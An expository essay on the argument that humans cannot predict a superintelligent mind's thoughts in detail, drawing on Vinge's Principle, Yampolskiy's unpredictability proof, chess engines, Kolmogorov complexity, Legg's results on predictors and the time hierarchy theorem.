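# The magic-compression argument against predicting superintelligent minds

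## The argument, step by step

The conclusion of the magic-compression argument is that no human can work out in advance, in any detail, what a superintelligence would think. A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. To follow its thoughts, a person would need a model of it small enough to run in a human head and still good enough to reach the same conclusions. Shrinking the mind that much without losing any of its ability would be close to magic.

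People still forecast that superintelligent systems would, for example, gather resources or beat any human at any game they tried to win. If people cannot work out the thoughts behind such behaviour, these forecasts may be guesswork. They may also be sound, since people can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. We need to know exactly what the argument proves to tell which is the case.

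The *target mind* is the more capable mind whose thoughts, actions or results someone tries to predict. The *predictor* is the person or system making the prediction, which in this argument has less computing power or skill than the target mind. For example, a passenger guessing which way the driver will turn at the next junction is a predictor whose only disadvantage is knowing the area less well.

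A *compressed model* is a model of the target mind that is smaller than the mind itself or takes less computation to run. Things without minds can have compressed models too. A bus timetable, for example, is a small model of a whole fleet of buses, their drivers and the traffic they meet.

A *lossless* compressed model reproduces every detail of what it models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example that works as one in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A coin lies heads up on a table and turns over once a minute. The rule "heads after an even number of minutes" gives the right face after a hundred minutes, and for every minute in between, without anyone having to picture each turn. A *lossy* model drops some detail to save space or time. The timetable is lossy because it gives the time the bus should come but not who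 will be driving.

### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A human brain can do far less computation than the target mind.
2. To predict the target mind's thoughts in detail is to arrive at the same conclusions.
3. The predictor therefore needs a compressed model of the target mind that fits in a human head and loses nothing that matters.
4. Such a model would itself be as capable as the target mind, at human cost.
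5. No such model is available, so a human predictor cannot predict the target mind's thoughts in detail.

Premise 1 rules out copying. A brain with computing power to spare could simply run the target mind step by step, without compressing anything. The premise has to be about the computation a brain can do before the answer is due, since a prediction that arrives after the event is useless. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In principle, a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its computations by hand, but the commenter grants that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The premise also has to be about a brain on its own, so the Arbital entry includes the qualifier "without machine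 aid". If someone used a computer big enough to run the target mind, the computer would be doing the predicting.

The second premise is easier to defend than it looks because it needs to hold in only one direction. A train of thought includes its conclusions, so anyone who could predict every step of a physician's reasoning about a patient would also predict the diagnosis. The reverse does not follow, but the argument does not need it. A person may know what the physician will conclude, perhaps because the rash is unmistakable, without knowing how she will reach that conclusion. The words "in detail" also matter, because the argument does not rule out predicting something general about the physician's thoughts, such as that she will think about the rash at some point.

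Most of the difficulty in premise 3 lies in the phrase "nothing that matters". The model can omit details such as the temperature of the target mind's processors, but it must keep whatever could change a conclusion. How much a predictor could leave out depends on how the target mind reasons. Stephen Wolfram notes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that a typical human vocabulary is about 30,000 words, while even today's neural networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no word in any human language. If the target mind reasons with such concepts, a model built from human ones will lose them. But Wolfram also asks whether these concepts are useful beyond the one place in the network where they arise, or are incidental by-products of compression. If many are incidental, a predictor might discard them and still reach the right conclusions, so the number of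 unnamed concepts does not show how much of the target mind a predictor has to keep.

Premise 4 introduces the "magic" in the argument. If the compressed model reaches every conclusion that the target mind reaches, then whoever runs it has those conclusions too and can act on them. This is close to what alignment theorists call Vinge's Principle, the claim that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a rich domain, because one would then be as capable as the agent in that domain. Premise 4 adds that the model would reach these conclusions with only the computation available to a single brain, although the target mind used vastly more.

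That leaves premise 5, which has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that nobody now has such a model. This is hard to deny, because a person with a head-sized working copy of a superintelligence would be superintelligent, and nobody is. The strong reading is that no such model could exist, and premise 1 does not establish that. Suppose engineers built an enormous computer to simulate Yudkowsky's coin atom by atom. The machine would do far more computation than any brain, but a child could still predict which face it would report, because a huge computation sometimes has a tiny equivalent. A superintelligence would presumably waste much less effort than this machine, but how much less depends on the target mind and can't be inferred from the size of a human head. The weak reading is enough for anyone trying to forecast today, but only the strong one would rule out a better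 predictor later.

### Thoughts, actions and results

"Predicting a superintelligence" can mean predicting at least three things: its thoughts (the intermediate reasoning), its actions (what it does at each step), or the results (the state of the world that its actions bring about).

In a second example, Yudkowsky imagines that he is visiting an unfamiliar city and a local friend is driving him to the airport. He cannot tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction. He knows even less about the friend's reasoning, which may involve roadworks, a shortcut or just habit. Yet he is confident that they will arrive at the airport, and he would be as confident if they had started from another part of town. His model of the friend is extremely lossy. It contains little more than that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the roads and plans well enough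 to get him there, but this is enough to predict the result.

Premise 2 of the magic-compression argument and its conclusion in premise 5 are only about thoughts. How far the argument applies to actions varies. A chess move is the conclusion of the player's thinking, so someone who could always predict the move would know what that thinking was meant to produce. A left turn in traffic reveals much less about the driver's thinking, and a passenger might predict it correctly for the wrong reason. A proof that thoughts are unpredictable would therefore not automatically cover actions, and writers who want to show that actions are unpredictable argue for it separately. Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives.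 That claim still allows for predictions that are rough or only sometimes correct.

Results can also be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to minds. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* discusses chaos, in which tiny measurement errors in some physical systems grow over time until forecasts are worthless. This limits a superintelligence's predictions as well as a person's, because every instrument has finite precision. The magic-compression argument rests instead on the difference between two minds, so it would apply even with perfect instruments.

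### From a rejected story to alignment theory

The phrase "magic compression" has no known author, but the ideas combined in the five premises can be traced back to science fiction.

In 1966 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a surgically altered chimpanzee with human-level intelligence and a wireless link to an enormous database. The natural sequel was a story about the first human to receive the same amplification, but Vinge never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and John Campbell, the magazine editor who had published the chimpanzee story, rejected it. The wiki entry *Vinge's Law* quotes Vinge's recollection of how Campbell's letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

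Vinge concluded from this that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage. Failing that, a writer could show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell had done in one of his stories. Vinge later noticed that an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had used another device, making the superman senile. All of these devices spare the author from portraying a superhuman mind at full strength.

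Vinge's Law is the general rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. The lesson is Vinge's, but *Vinge's Law* credits the wording to Yudkowsky. The reason it gives is nearly the same as premises 2 and 4, applied to fiction. An author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would really think.

In a guide to writing intelligent characters, Yudkowsky describes three ways that writers cheat. An author can go back and plant useful objects in earlier chapters, so that the character seems to improvise brilliantly with whatever is at hand. The author can also choose only puzzles that the character is able to solve, or decree that a clever-sounding plan works, when in life many such plans fail. Yudkowsky thinks these tricks stretch the law only a little, because the author still has to put in real thought to get any intelligence out. A forecaster can't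 use any of them, because all three depend on the author's control over the world of the story.

The novelist Larry Niven pointed out that an author can spend months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds. This makes it fairly easy to write a character who thinks *faster* than people, but writing one who thinks *better* remains very hard. The distinction matters for premise 1, which measures minds by computation alone. If a target mind's only advantage were speed, a slower predictor could follow its reasoning afterwards, or even beforehand given a long enough start. If the target thought better, the predictor might fail however early it started.

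The idea then passed into alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their builders intend, where it became a constraint on design. According to Arbital, an AI system that builds a more capable successor, or rewrites its own code, must approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will sense, what internal state it will be in or what it will do. Alignment theorists think the builder can still have some basis for this decision, because it can be fairly sure of the result of a smarter agent's actions while unsure of the particular actions. They coined the term Vingean uncertainty for this state.

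In the passage about Campbell's letter, Vinge wrote that once there are intelligences greater than ours, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes "beyond our understanding". He compared the predictor's position to that of a dog, which could never have predicted television, though Mark Twain could have. The comparison works well for thoughts and inventions but less well for results, since a dog that cannot conceive of television can still tell from the sound of a tin opening that its owner is about to feed it. Vinge also did not keep strictly to his own rule. The abstract of his 1993 essay on the technological singularity, which survives in a copy under the title *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, forecasts that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence is created. That is a forecast in outline, meaning a prediction of results or general kinds of behaviour but not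 of particular thoughts and actions.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, takes the opposite view. It points out that chess programs understand the game better than any human expert, mostly through the same general concepts. It also argues that a superintelligent system's advice on making more paperclips would probably not look like "unrecognizable magic", because the job would still consist of bringing in ore, rearranging its atoms and shipping the product. Both examples favor the post's view because people already understand chess and paperclip production well, whereas a superintelligence might work on problems that nobody has yet framed.

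Both sides could accept all five premises. They could agree that we can't predict a superintelligence's thoughts in detail and still disagree about whether we can forecast anything about what it would bring about, which is the question the airport example raises.

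## Why predicting every move would mean being as capable

Premise 4 is that a model which reaches all of the target mind's conclusions would be as capable as the target mind. The usual defence is the copying argument, usually illustrated with Deep Blue. Suppose an ordinary club player could always predict Deep Blue's next move. In a match against Kasparov, she could play the move she predicted at every turn. *Chess and Informatics* gives the score of the 1997 match as 3.5 to 2.5 to Deep Blue. If Kasparov replied as he did then, she would beat him by the same score. Club players can't do that, so they can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

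The same goes for the people who built the machine. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* concludes that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to intuit its exact moves to make it superhuman. If they had kept that ability, they could have challenged Kasparov themselves.

Under Vinge's Principle, predicting an agent's every move in any rich domain would require being at least as capable as the agent in that domain. *What is Vinge's principle?* explains that only intelligence within the domain counts. Deep Blue could only play chess, yet its programmers could not predict its exact moves. Knowing the goal isn't enough either, since everyone knew that Deep Blue was playing to win.

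Copying also requires the predictor to be able to perform the predicted action. This is easy in chess, where anyone can move the pieces, but a coach may know every movement in a gymnast's routine and still be unable to perform it. Thoughts don't raise this problem, because someone who has correctly predicted a conclusion already has it. Premise 4 is therefore safest when applied to thoughts, which is how the magic-compression argument uses it.

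### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the copying argument into a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of the claim and derives something impossible from it.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
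4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in line 1 is false.

Line 2 follows only if "accurately" in line 1 means exactly and every time. Line 3 measures how smart people are by their decisions, regardless of how they reach them. By this measure, a student who has memorised the answer to every possible exam question is as good as one who can work out every answer. This is the right measure for anyone who cares about what a mind can do, though it may seem generous to the first student.

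Line 4 is a definition, so the proof uses no facts about brains, computers or compression and applies to any kind of superintelligence. But it can't show how far a human prediction would fall short. Yampolskiy suggests measuring this by "Bayesian surprise", the amount by which a predictor's beliefs change when she sees what the agent does. As a rule of thumb, he takes the surprise to be proportional to the gap in intelligence. This may often be roughly right, but the five-line proof doesn't support it.

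The converse of the proof does not hold, because an agent that people cannot predict need not be smarter than they are. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital about an AI that surprises people by searching among options they find hard to handle, even though it is less competent than they are overall. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls AI systems "inherently unpredictable" because they learn how to achieve goals without anyone telling them how. His reason does not depend on copying and would apply to a very stupid system as well as to a superintelligence.

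### Predictions that are nearly right

Yampolskiy grants that statistical predictions may still beat chance. Some rough predictions take no skill. In Arbital's example, Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, and someone who knows only the rules of chess gives each a probability of 5%. She is certain to be well calibrated, meaning that the moves she calls 5% likely are played 5% of the time. A decent player can do better by giving very little probability to moves that lose the queen for nothing.

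Such predictions come with little ability. Arbital's example is RandomBlue, a player that picks each move at random according to the probabilities someone has assigned to Deep Blue's moves. If every legal move gets 5%, RandomBlue plays like a person who has just learned how the pieces move.

Even very good predictions can leave RandomBlue well short of Deep Blue. Suppose the predictor always assigns probability *p* to Deep Blue's actual move. The chance that RandomBlue matches Deep Blue's choice on every move of an *n*-move game is then *pⁿ*. For a forty-move game, this is about 1.5% if *p* is 90%. If *p* is 99%, it is about 67%, so about one game in three would still contain at least one move that Deep Blue would not have played.

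How much a wrong prediction matters depends on the domain. In chess, the wrong move may be almost as good as the right one, or it may lose the game. Someone who correctly predicts a sommelier's choice nine times out of ten will probably still serve an acceptable wine the tenth time. Premise 4 is strictly true only of a model that predicts everything correctly. A model that is right most of the time may have most of the target mind's ability in a domain where errors are minor, but very little of it where errors are serious.

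The argument still allows for lossy models of a superintelligence. A person might predict many of its decisions with accuracy well above chance without coming close to its ability, but she couldn't rely on those predictions where a single mistake could ruin her.

### Late predictions and borrowed ones

Like premise 1, line 2 of the proof assumes that the prediction arrives in time. A club player who needed a week to work out each of Deep Blue's moves could get every one right and still lose every game on time. The Arbital commenter who suggested working through Deep Blue's computations by hand argues that if intelligence means efficiency and not speed, Deep Blue may not have been more intelligent than people. On his view, Vinge's Principle would apply to Deep Blue only under a time limit, though in practice there nearly always is one.

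Some people can also predict a mind's conclusion, but only after that mind has done the hard part. A junior detective who is shown the muddy boots an inspector found may correctly predict whom the inspector will accuse. He couldn't have solved the case alone, though, because he would never have thought to look in the boot room. This difference is easy to miss in chess, where the board shows both players everything they need to choose a move. Outside chess, much of a mind's ability lies in deciding what to look at, and someone who predicts only its final answers doesn't gain that skill.

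A predictor can also get the answer from a machine. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, Watson (IBM's quiz-playing program) and AlphaZero (DeepMind's game-playing program) did not know which specific decision their systems would make at every turn. They could not work it out in their heads, but any of them could have run a second copy of the program from the same position to find out. This works only if the program is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same decision in the same position.

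Running a second copy is simulation, and it needs no compression because the copy is full-sized. It doesn't refute the copying argument, since a club player who could consult a second Deep Blue would play as well as Deep Blue. Premise 1 already excludes such help, because it is about a brain on its own. The method is less attractive with a superintelligence, because the second copy would be another superintelligence to worry about.

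### Games that cannot be played any better

In some domains, people can predict a superintelligence's moves exactly. Suppose it is playing noughts and crosses, and its opponent has two crosses in a row with an empty square at the end. Unless the superintelligence can win immediately, it will put its nought in that square, and a child could predict that.

*What is Vinge's principle?* defines a rich domain as one too complicated for perfect decisions at a given level of intelligence. Noughts and crosses is not rich for an adult, who can learn to play it perfectly and will then draw with any other perfect player, however clever. Premise 4 still holds, since an adult who predicts the superintelligence's moves in the game is as good at it as the superintelligence. Vinge's Principle doesn't apply, because nobody can play better than the adult. The rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap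 in intelligence also fails here.

Even in a solved game, a player may not be able to predict which of several equally good moves her opponent will choose. With perfect play, noughts and crosses ends in a draw whichever square the first player takes, so nobody can tell from the rules alone where a superintelligence would start. Her uncertainty does not come from a lack of skill, and a wrong guess about the opening would not put her at a disadvantage.

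A program that plays a simple game can itself be simple. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) grants that people can check a fixed program for noughts and crosses line by line. He calls such a program fully controllable, explainable and safe, and treats it as the trivially easy case.

Chess endgames show that the same domain can be rich for one predictor and not for another. According to *Truth from Zero* (2017), Victor Zakharov and Vladimir Makhnichev used a supercomputer at Moscow State University to tabulate perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Winning some of these positions takes more than 500 moves, including many that no human player, or chess program of the time without the tables, would find. Someone who can look up the tables can predict a perfect opponent's moves in these endgames, except where several are equally good, but someone who only knows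 that the tables exist can't.

Arbital adds that we should expect unpredictability unless a domain is "sufficiently closed" as well as simple. In a closed game, nothing outside the rules can affect the result. A superintelligence that wanted to win at noughts and crosses might offer its opponent a thousand pounds to leave a row unblocked. The rules would still be simple, but the result would now also depend on everything the superintelligence knows about people and money. Most of what people want to forecast about superintelligent systems happens in domains that are neither simple nor closed.

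### Predicting and imitating

According to the copying argument, a perfect predictor must be at least as capable as the mind it predicts. Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that the predictor may need to be more capable, because predicting exactly what someone wrote can be harder than writing something of the same kind. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series train by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in text that people have written. Yudkowsky was responding to the claim that these models could never become smarter than humans because they learn from human text.

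One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash function turns a text, the plaintext, into a string of characters that looks random. Computing the hash is quick, but with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the plaintext from it. The writer can easily add a convincing line to the list by thinking of a phrase, computing its hash, and putting the hash first. A reader who sees only the hash and has to predict the phrase must break the hash function, which the writer never had to do.

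A commenter on the post makes the same point with a coin. Anyone can simulate a coin by producing heads half the time, but predicting how a particular coin will land is much harder.

The hash example works only if the plaintext is hard to guess. If every phrase on the page were a common password, a predictor could hash a few thousand common passwords and look for a match. Commenters on the post argued over a related case, in which a model has to write both the hash and the plaintext. The model could produce a matching pair by choosing a phrase first and then hashing it. But training rewards it for predicting the pair that is on the page, so one commenter expects it to learn to write a random-looking hash followed by an unrelated phrase. A system trained to predict would then write a less convincing list than a person could in five minutes with a hash function.

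For premise 4, this means that greater capability does not always allow better prediction. If a superintelligence chose a long password at random, an equally capable twin could not predict it. Matching the target mind's capability may be necessary for predicting its every output, but it isn't always sufficient. The predictor's task is easier than this suggests, because premise 3 requires her to keep only what matters. For most purposes, she only needs to know that the password will be hard to guess.

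In the longest reply to the post, the commenter accepts that learning from human text does not limit a system to human intelligence, but rejects Yudkowsky's claim that it is a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. He objects that human brains constantly predict sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting all the text on the internet. He also argues that a hard task doesn't make whoever attempts it clever. As an example, he offers his readers a million dollars to solve a famous open problem in mathematics within five minutes, and doubts that the offer has made any of them smarter. Yudkowsky replies that he meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He agrees that it would be false to say GPT's task is harder than the brain's if both were done perfectly.

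Another commenter thinks near-perfect prediction is so implausible for a system of realistic size that its difficulty is hardly worth discussing. Others replied that the post only had to show that imitation sets no ceiling. A later reviewer, in another copy of the discussion, defends the post on similar grounds, arguing that the training task still rewards a system for improving after it reaches human level. This defence seems right for language models. It doesn't establish how close to perfect any of them will get, but premise 4 requires only that perfect prediction would take at least as much ability as the target mind has.

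The same discussion includes cases in which predicting something takes much less work than producing it. A formula such as *e⁻ⁿ* gives a result without going through the steps in between, as does the rule for the coin that turns over once a minute. A machine that has watched a roomful of toddlers cry at *Bambi* could predict tears at other stories in which a parent dies, without feeling sad. Someone who has lived through several lockdowns might correctly predict the next one without analysing the data behind the government's decision. The commenter who gives the last two examples thinks this works for intelligent actions that repeat or closely resemble something the predictor has already seen, but that nobody can reliably predict genuinely novel intelligent actions without being intelligent.

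### Would a superintelligence leave a shortcut unused?

If there are shortcuts for predicting formulas and toddlers, there might be one for predicting a superintelligence too. The efficiency version of premise 4 is meant to rule this out. Suppose a model small enough for a human head could reach all of the target mind's conclusions. The target mind would then be using vastly more computation than it needed. A mind that capable would presumably notice, switch to the more efficient method, and use the freed computation to think about something else. Any shortcut good enough to make the mind predictable would therefore already be part of how it thinks, so the human predictor would have no shortcut that the mind wasn't already using.

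This argument assumes that the target mind, or whoever builds it, can find the shortcut. A shortcut can exist for a long time before anyone discovers it. The argument also assumes that the target mind can change how it thinks and that the saving is worth the effort. A superintelligence with computing power to spare might keep a wasteful method that works.

Deep Blue did not meet these conditions. Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that modern programs play much better chess with much less computing power. Better methods that needed less computation were therefore possible in 1997, but nobody had found them, and Deep Blue could not redesign itself. The modern programs are not quite compressed models of Deep Blue, since a stronger program will often choose different moves, and a person can't run them in their head either. But Deep Blue shows that a system can beat the best human player in the world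 while wasting most of its computation.

The word "efficient" can be misleading here because it can describe either how well a mind chooses or how little computation it wastes. Arbital describes players as believing in something like Deep Blue's "instrumental efficiency", meaning roughly that they don't expect to find a better move than the one it chooses. A mind can be efficient in this sense and still use far more computation than it needs. The efficiency version of premise 4 requires the mind to avoid wasting computation as well, and good decisions alone don't show that it does.

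The efficiency version of the argument can work even if the target mind wastes some computation. If that mind used a million times as much computation as a human brain, a model of it could fit in a human head only if all but one part in a million of that computation were unnecessary. Even if 99% were wasted, the rest would still be ten thousand times too large. If the mind used only ten times as much computation as a brain, 90% waste would be enough for a model to fit, and Deep Blue makes that much waste plausible. The efficiency version is therefore most convincing for minds far beyond ours and much less convincing for the first ones to overtake us.

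## What mathematics proves about small predictors

Premise 3 requires a compressed model of the target mind that fits in a human head and loses nothing that matters. Mathematicians can prove, for some kinds of object, whether a compressed model exists and how much computation it would take to run. Their results also bear on premise 2, because they help show when a predictor can reach a conclusion without repeating the work that produced it.

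### Most strings have no shorter description

The standard measure of how much something can be compressed is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a string of 0s and 1s, this is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string that repeats "01" a million times has a very low complexity, because a one- or two-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

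The exact figure depends on the programming language, but not by much. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) explains that changing the language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount. A program in one language can always begin with a translator for the other, and the translator is the same length however long the string is.

A short counting proof shows that most strings hardly compress at all. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Shortening one by more than *k* bits requires a program of fewer than *n* − *k* bits that prints it. Only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 programs are that short, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be compressed that much. Among the million or so strings of 20 bits, for example, at most 1,023 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

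Allowing mistakes makes a description shorter, but by less than one might hope. Guessing gets about half the bits of a random string right, but by a standard result in information theory, a description that gets 90% of them right must still be about 53% as long as the string, if the string is long. If a superintelligence's thoughts resembled a random string, even a fairly inaccurate model of them would be enormous.

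### A long record can have a short description

Thoughts are not random strings, however, because some process produces them. Suppose the target mind is a deterministic program of *L* bits, and we want a complete record of its first *N* steps. Instead of the record, we can store the program, the number *N*, and a short instruction to run the program for *N* steps and print each one. Writing *N* in binary takes about log₂ *N* bits, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the record, given the mind's inputs, is at most about *L* + log₂ *N*.

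For a trillion trillion steps, the second term is only about 80 bits, the size of ten letters of ordinary text. A complete transcript of a superintelligence's thoughts could therefore have a description barely longer than the superintelligence's own program. The counting proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns typical strings and such a transcript would be a rare exception.

The first term, *L*, could still be large. Wolfram puts the number of connections in a human brain at perhaps 100 trillion, and a program that needed just one bit for each would fill more than 12 terabytes. A target mind of that size might not fit in a human brain alongside everything the brain already stores. But a mind can have a shorter description than its size suggests. If engineers make a superintelligence by training a neural network, *L* is at most about the combined length of the training code, the training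 data and any random numbers they used, because anyone with these could repeat the training. This may be much shorter than the finished network, though the data alone would probably be far more than a person could memorise.

The condition "given the mind's inputs" also matters, because a superintelligence that reads the news every morning will think about things that no model of its program contains. Even with a perfect model of the mind, a predictor would also have to know tomorrow's news. This limit on prediction comes from ignorance of the world, not from the difficulty of compressing a mind.

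### Short to store and long to run

A model that fits in a human head must be small enough to remember and quick enough to run there. A small model can still be far too slow. Suppose that a chess engine is small enough to store on a phone, and that on a powerful computer it examines 100 million positions a second, or six billion in a minute. Even with the whole program printed out, a person who worked through that minute's search by hand, at one position a minute and without sleep, would need about 11,400 years to find out which move the engine chose.

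The conclusion doesn't depend on the engine's exact speed. Even if the engine examined only a million positions a second, she would still need 114 years. One position a minute also overestimates her speed, because many modern engines judge positions with small neural networks that require thousands of arithmetic operations. She also couldn't do much of this in her head. Wolfram notes that adults can hold perhaps five to seven "chunks" in working memory, and gives this limit as one reason people can't generally run code in their brains.

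Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, introduced *logical depth* to identify objects that have a short description but take a long time to compute from it. The logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs nearly as short as the shortest one. Without this restriction, every string would be shallow, because a program that contains the whole string can print it quickly. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program is little more than a copy of the string and runs quickly.

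The tables of perfect play for chess endgames are probably deep. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a short program can compute the tables from them, but computing the seven-piece tables took a supercomputer. The tables may still turn out not to be deep, because someone could find a program that is both short and fast. Bennett also showed that a fast process with a short program is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. If a superintelligence's collected conclusions were deep, even an ingenious person starting from a short description of the mind could not produce them quickly.

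A single short answer can't be deep. Suppose the target mind spends a year deciding whether to accept an offer. Its answer is one word, and a program that prints "yes" is short and fast. The mind spent the year finding out whether that program or the one that prints "no" was the right one. Someone with no time to run the model could toss a coin and have an even chance of matching the answer, but she would be unlikely to match many such answers this way.

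### Sequences that defeat every short predictor

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, studied predictors that have to infer a pattern from data. His predictors are short programs with unlimited time and storage, so they don't have the chess engine's problem. Each one reads the first *n* digits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. The sequence must be computable, meaning that some program could generate it. A predictor *learns* the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

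Legg proved that for every *n* there is a computable sequence, with a Kolmogorov complexity of about *n*, that no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn. The proof starts with a single predictor. If we run it at each step and write down the opposite of its guess, it will be wrong every time. The resulting sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program that generates it is the predictor's program with an instruction to flip each guess.

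Legg constructs a single sequence on which every short predictor makes infinitely many mistakes. Each digit is the opposite of the guess made by whichever short predictor has made the fewest mistakes so far, so the leading predictor is wrong at every step. No short predictor can stop making mistakes, because the others' mistakes would accumulate until it took the lead, and it would then make another.

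A predictor can fail this test and still be very accurate. If the committee had a thousand members, the proof would guarantee only that each member made at least one mistake in every thousand steps or so. The number of possible members roughly doubles with each extra bit of length, so for large *n* the guaranteed error rate is tiny. Most forecasters would be very happy with a lossy model that made one mistake in every billion predictions, but that model would never learn the sequence in Legg's sense.

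Legg also proved that some extremely complex sequences are trivial to predict. For example, a random string of a billion bits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a billion bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right every time once the random part ends. Similarly, a retired professor may have more learning than any acquaintance could summarise and still turn down every dinner invitation. The complexity of a mind is therefore a poor guide to how hard any particular thing about it is to predict.

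Sequences that defeat short predictors also take an extremely long time to compute. Suppose that some program can produce the first *n* digits of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for every *n* beyond a certain point. Legg showed that a single short predictor can learn all such sequences. At 2ⁿ steps, a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to produce the first 100 digits. A superintelligence that had to reach its conclusions in a reasonable time would use far fewer steps, so Legg's theorem about the limits of short predictors doesn't apply to any mind that somebody could run.

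This does little to help a human predictor. Legg's short program finds the pattern by trying every program of up to *n* bits, each for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. Predicting the digit after the first hundred takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. The program is short only because it uses running time to make up for what it leaves out, much as the person with the printed chess engine has to. Legg adds that his results carry over to measures of complexity that count computing time. Under those measures, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

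Legg also proved that for any fixed system of mathematical axioms, there is a level of complexity beyond which no one can use those axioms to prove that a given program learns every sequence up to that level, although programs that do so exist. He estimates that for reasonable choices the limit is around 1,000 bits, which is fewer than 130 characters of text. He infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem does not establish the strong reading of premise 5, on which no adequate model of the target mind could exist, because failing to prove that a model works would not show that there isn't one.

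### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a theorem about running time, the *time hierarchy theorem*. It shows that a computer allowed more steps can solve problems that no program can solve in substantially fewer. For example, a program can solve some yes-or-no problems in about *n*³ steps, where *n* is the length of the input, but no program of any length can solve them in *n*² steps.

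The proof again works by contradicting a prediction. The problem is to take a program as input, run it on its own text for a limited number of steps, and give the opposite of its answer. Any program that always finished within the limit would get this wrong when given its own text, because it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. A program allowed somewhat more steps can run that program to the end and flip its answer.

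If some computations have no equivalent that takes substantially less computing power, then predicting a mind might take as much as the mind itself uses. This looks like a proof of the magic-compression argument. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on free will and physics, considers the suggestion that this limit should reassure people who fear that a machine could predict their choices. He replies that one agent, Alice, could still predict another, Bob, with only "a bit more computational power than Bob has". For large enough *n*, a program allowed *n*²·⁰⁰⁰¹ steps can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps.

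A person trying to predict a superintelligence can't use Alice's escape, because it requires slightly more computing power than the target has, and under premise 1 the person has less. The escape does mean that no mind is unpredictable to everyone. A slightly larger mind might be able to predict a superintelligence, and as far as computation goes, either might be able to predict people.

Aaronson therefore looks for limits on prediction in physics, asking whether Alice could gather enough information about Bob without destroying him. That may be very hard with a living brain, but it would be much easier with a superintelligence that ran on ordinary digital computers, since its developers could copy its program exactly.

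The theorem also does not establish how often a predictor below the limit would fail. Every such program fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or of no interest to anyone. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd recalls that he used to study a restaurant's menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would have. She presumably had no more computing power than he did, and she did not have to repeat his deliberation to predict his order.

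### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if the only general way to work out what it will do is to run its rules step by step. He thinks the world is full of such systems, including many that, unlike Legg's sequences, nobody designed to be difficult.

Aaronson's example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Aaronson describes it as a large grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A child could apply these rules, but simple starting patterns can grow into very complicated ones. No program can work out, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

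Parts of the game are still easy to predict. A *glider* is a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. After four million steps, it will have moved a million squares diagonally if nothing has blocked it. Wolfram calls such regularities "pockets of computational reducibility" and argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them. Brains cope with an irreducible world by finding and using these pockets. He suggests that a bigger brain might hold more of them in mind at once.

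On this view, a superintelligence would be good at predicting the world because it had found shortcuts that people had missed. A human predictor couldn't follow reasoning that relied on regularities she had never noticed, but she might share many of the target mind's simpler shortcuts, and those would let her predict some of its conclusions. Wolfram leaves open whether a bigger brain would look to people like the incomprehensible computation of many natural systems, or whether they could still talk meaningfully about what it can do.

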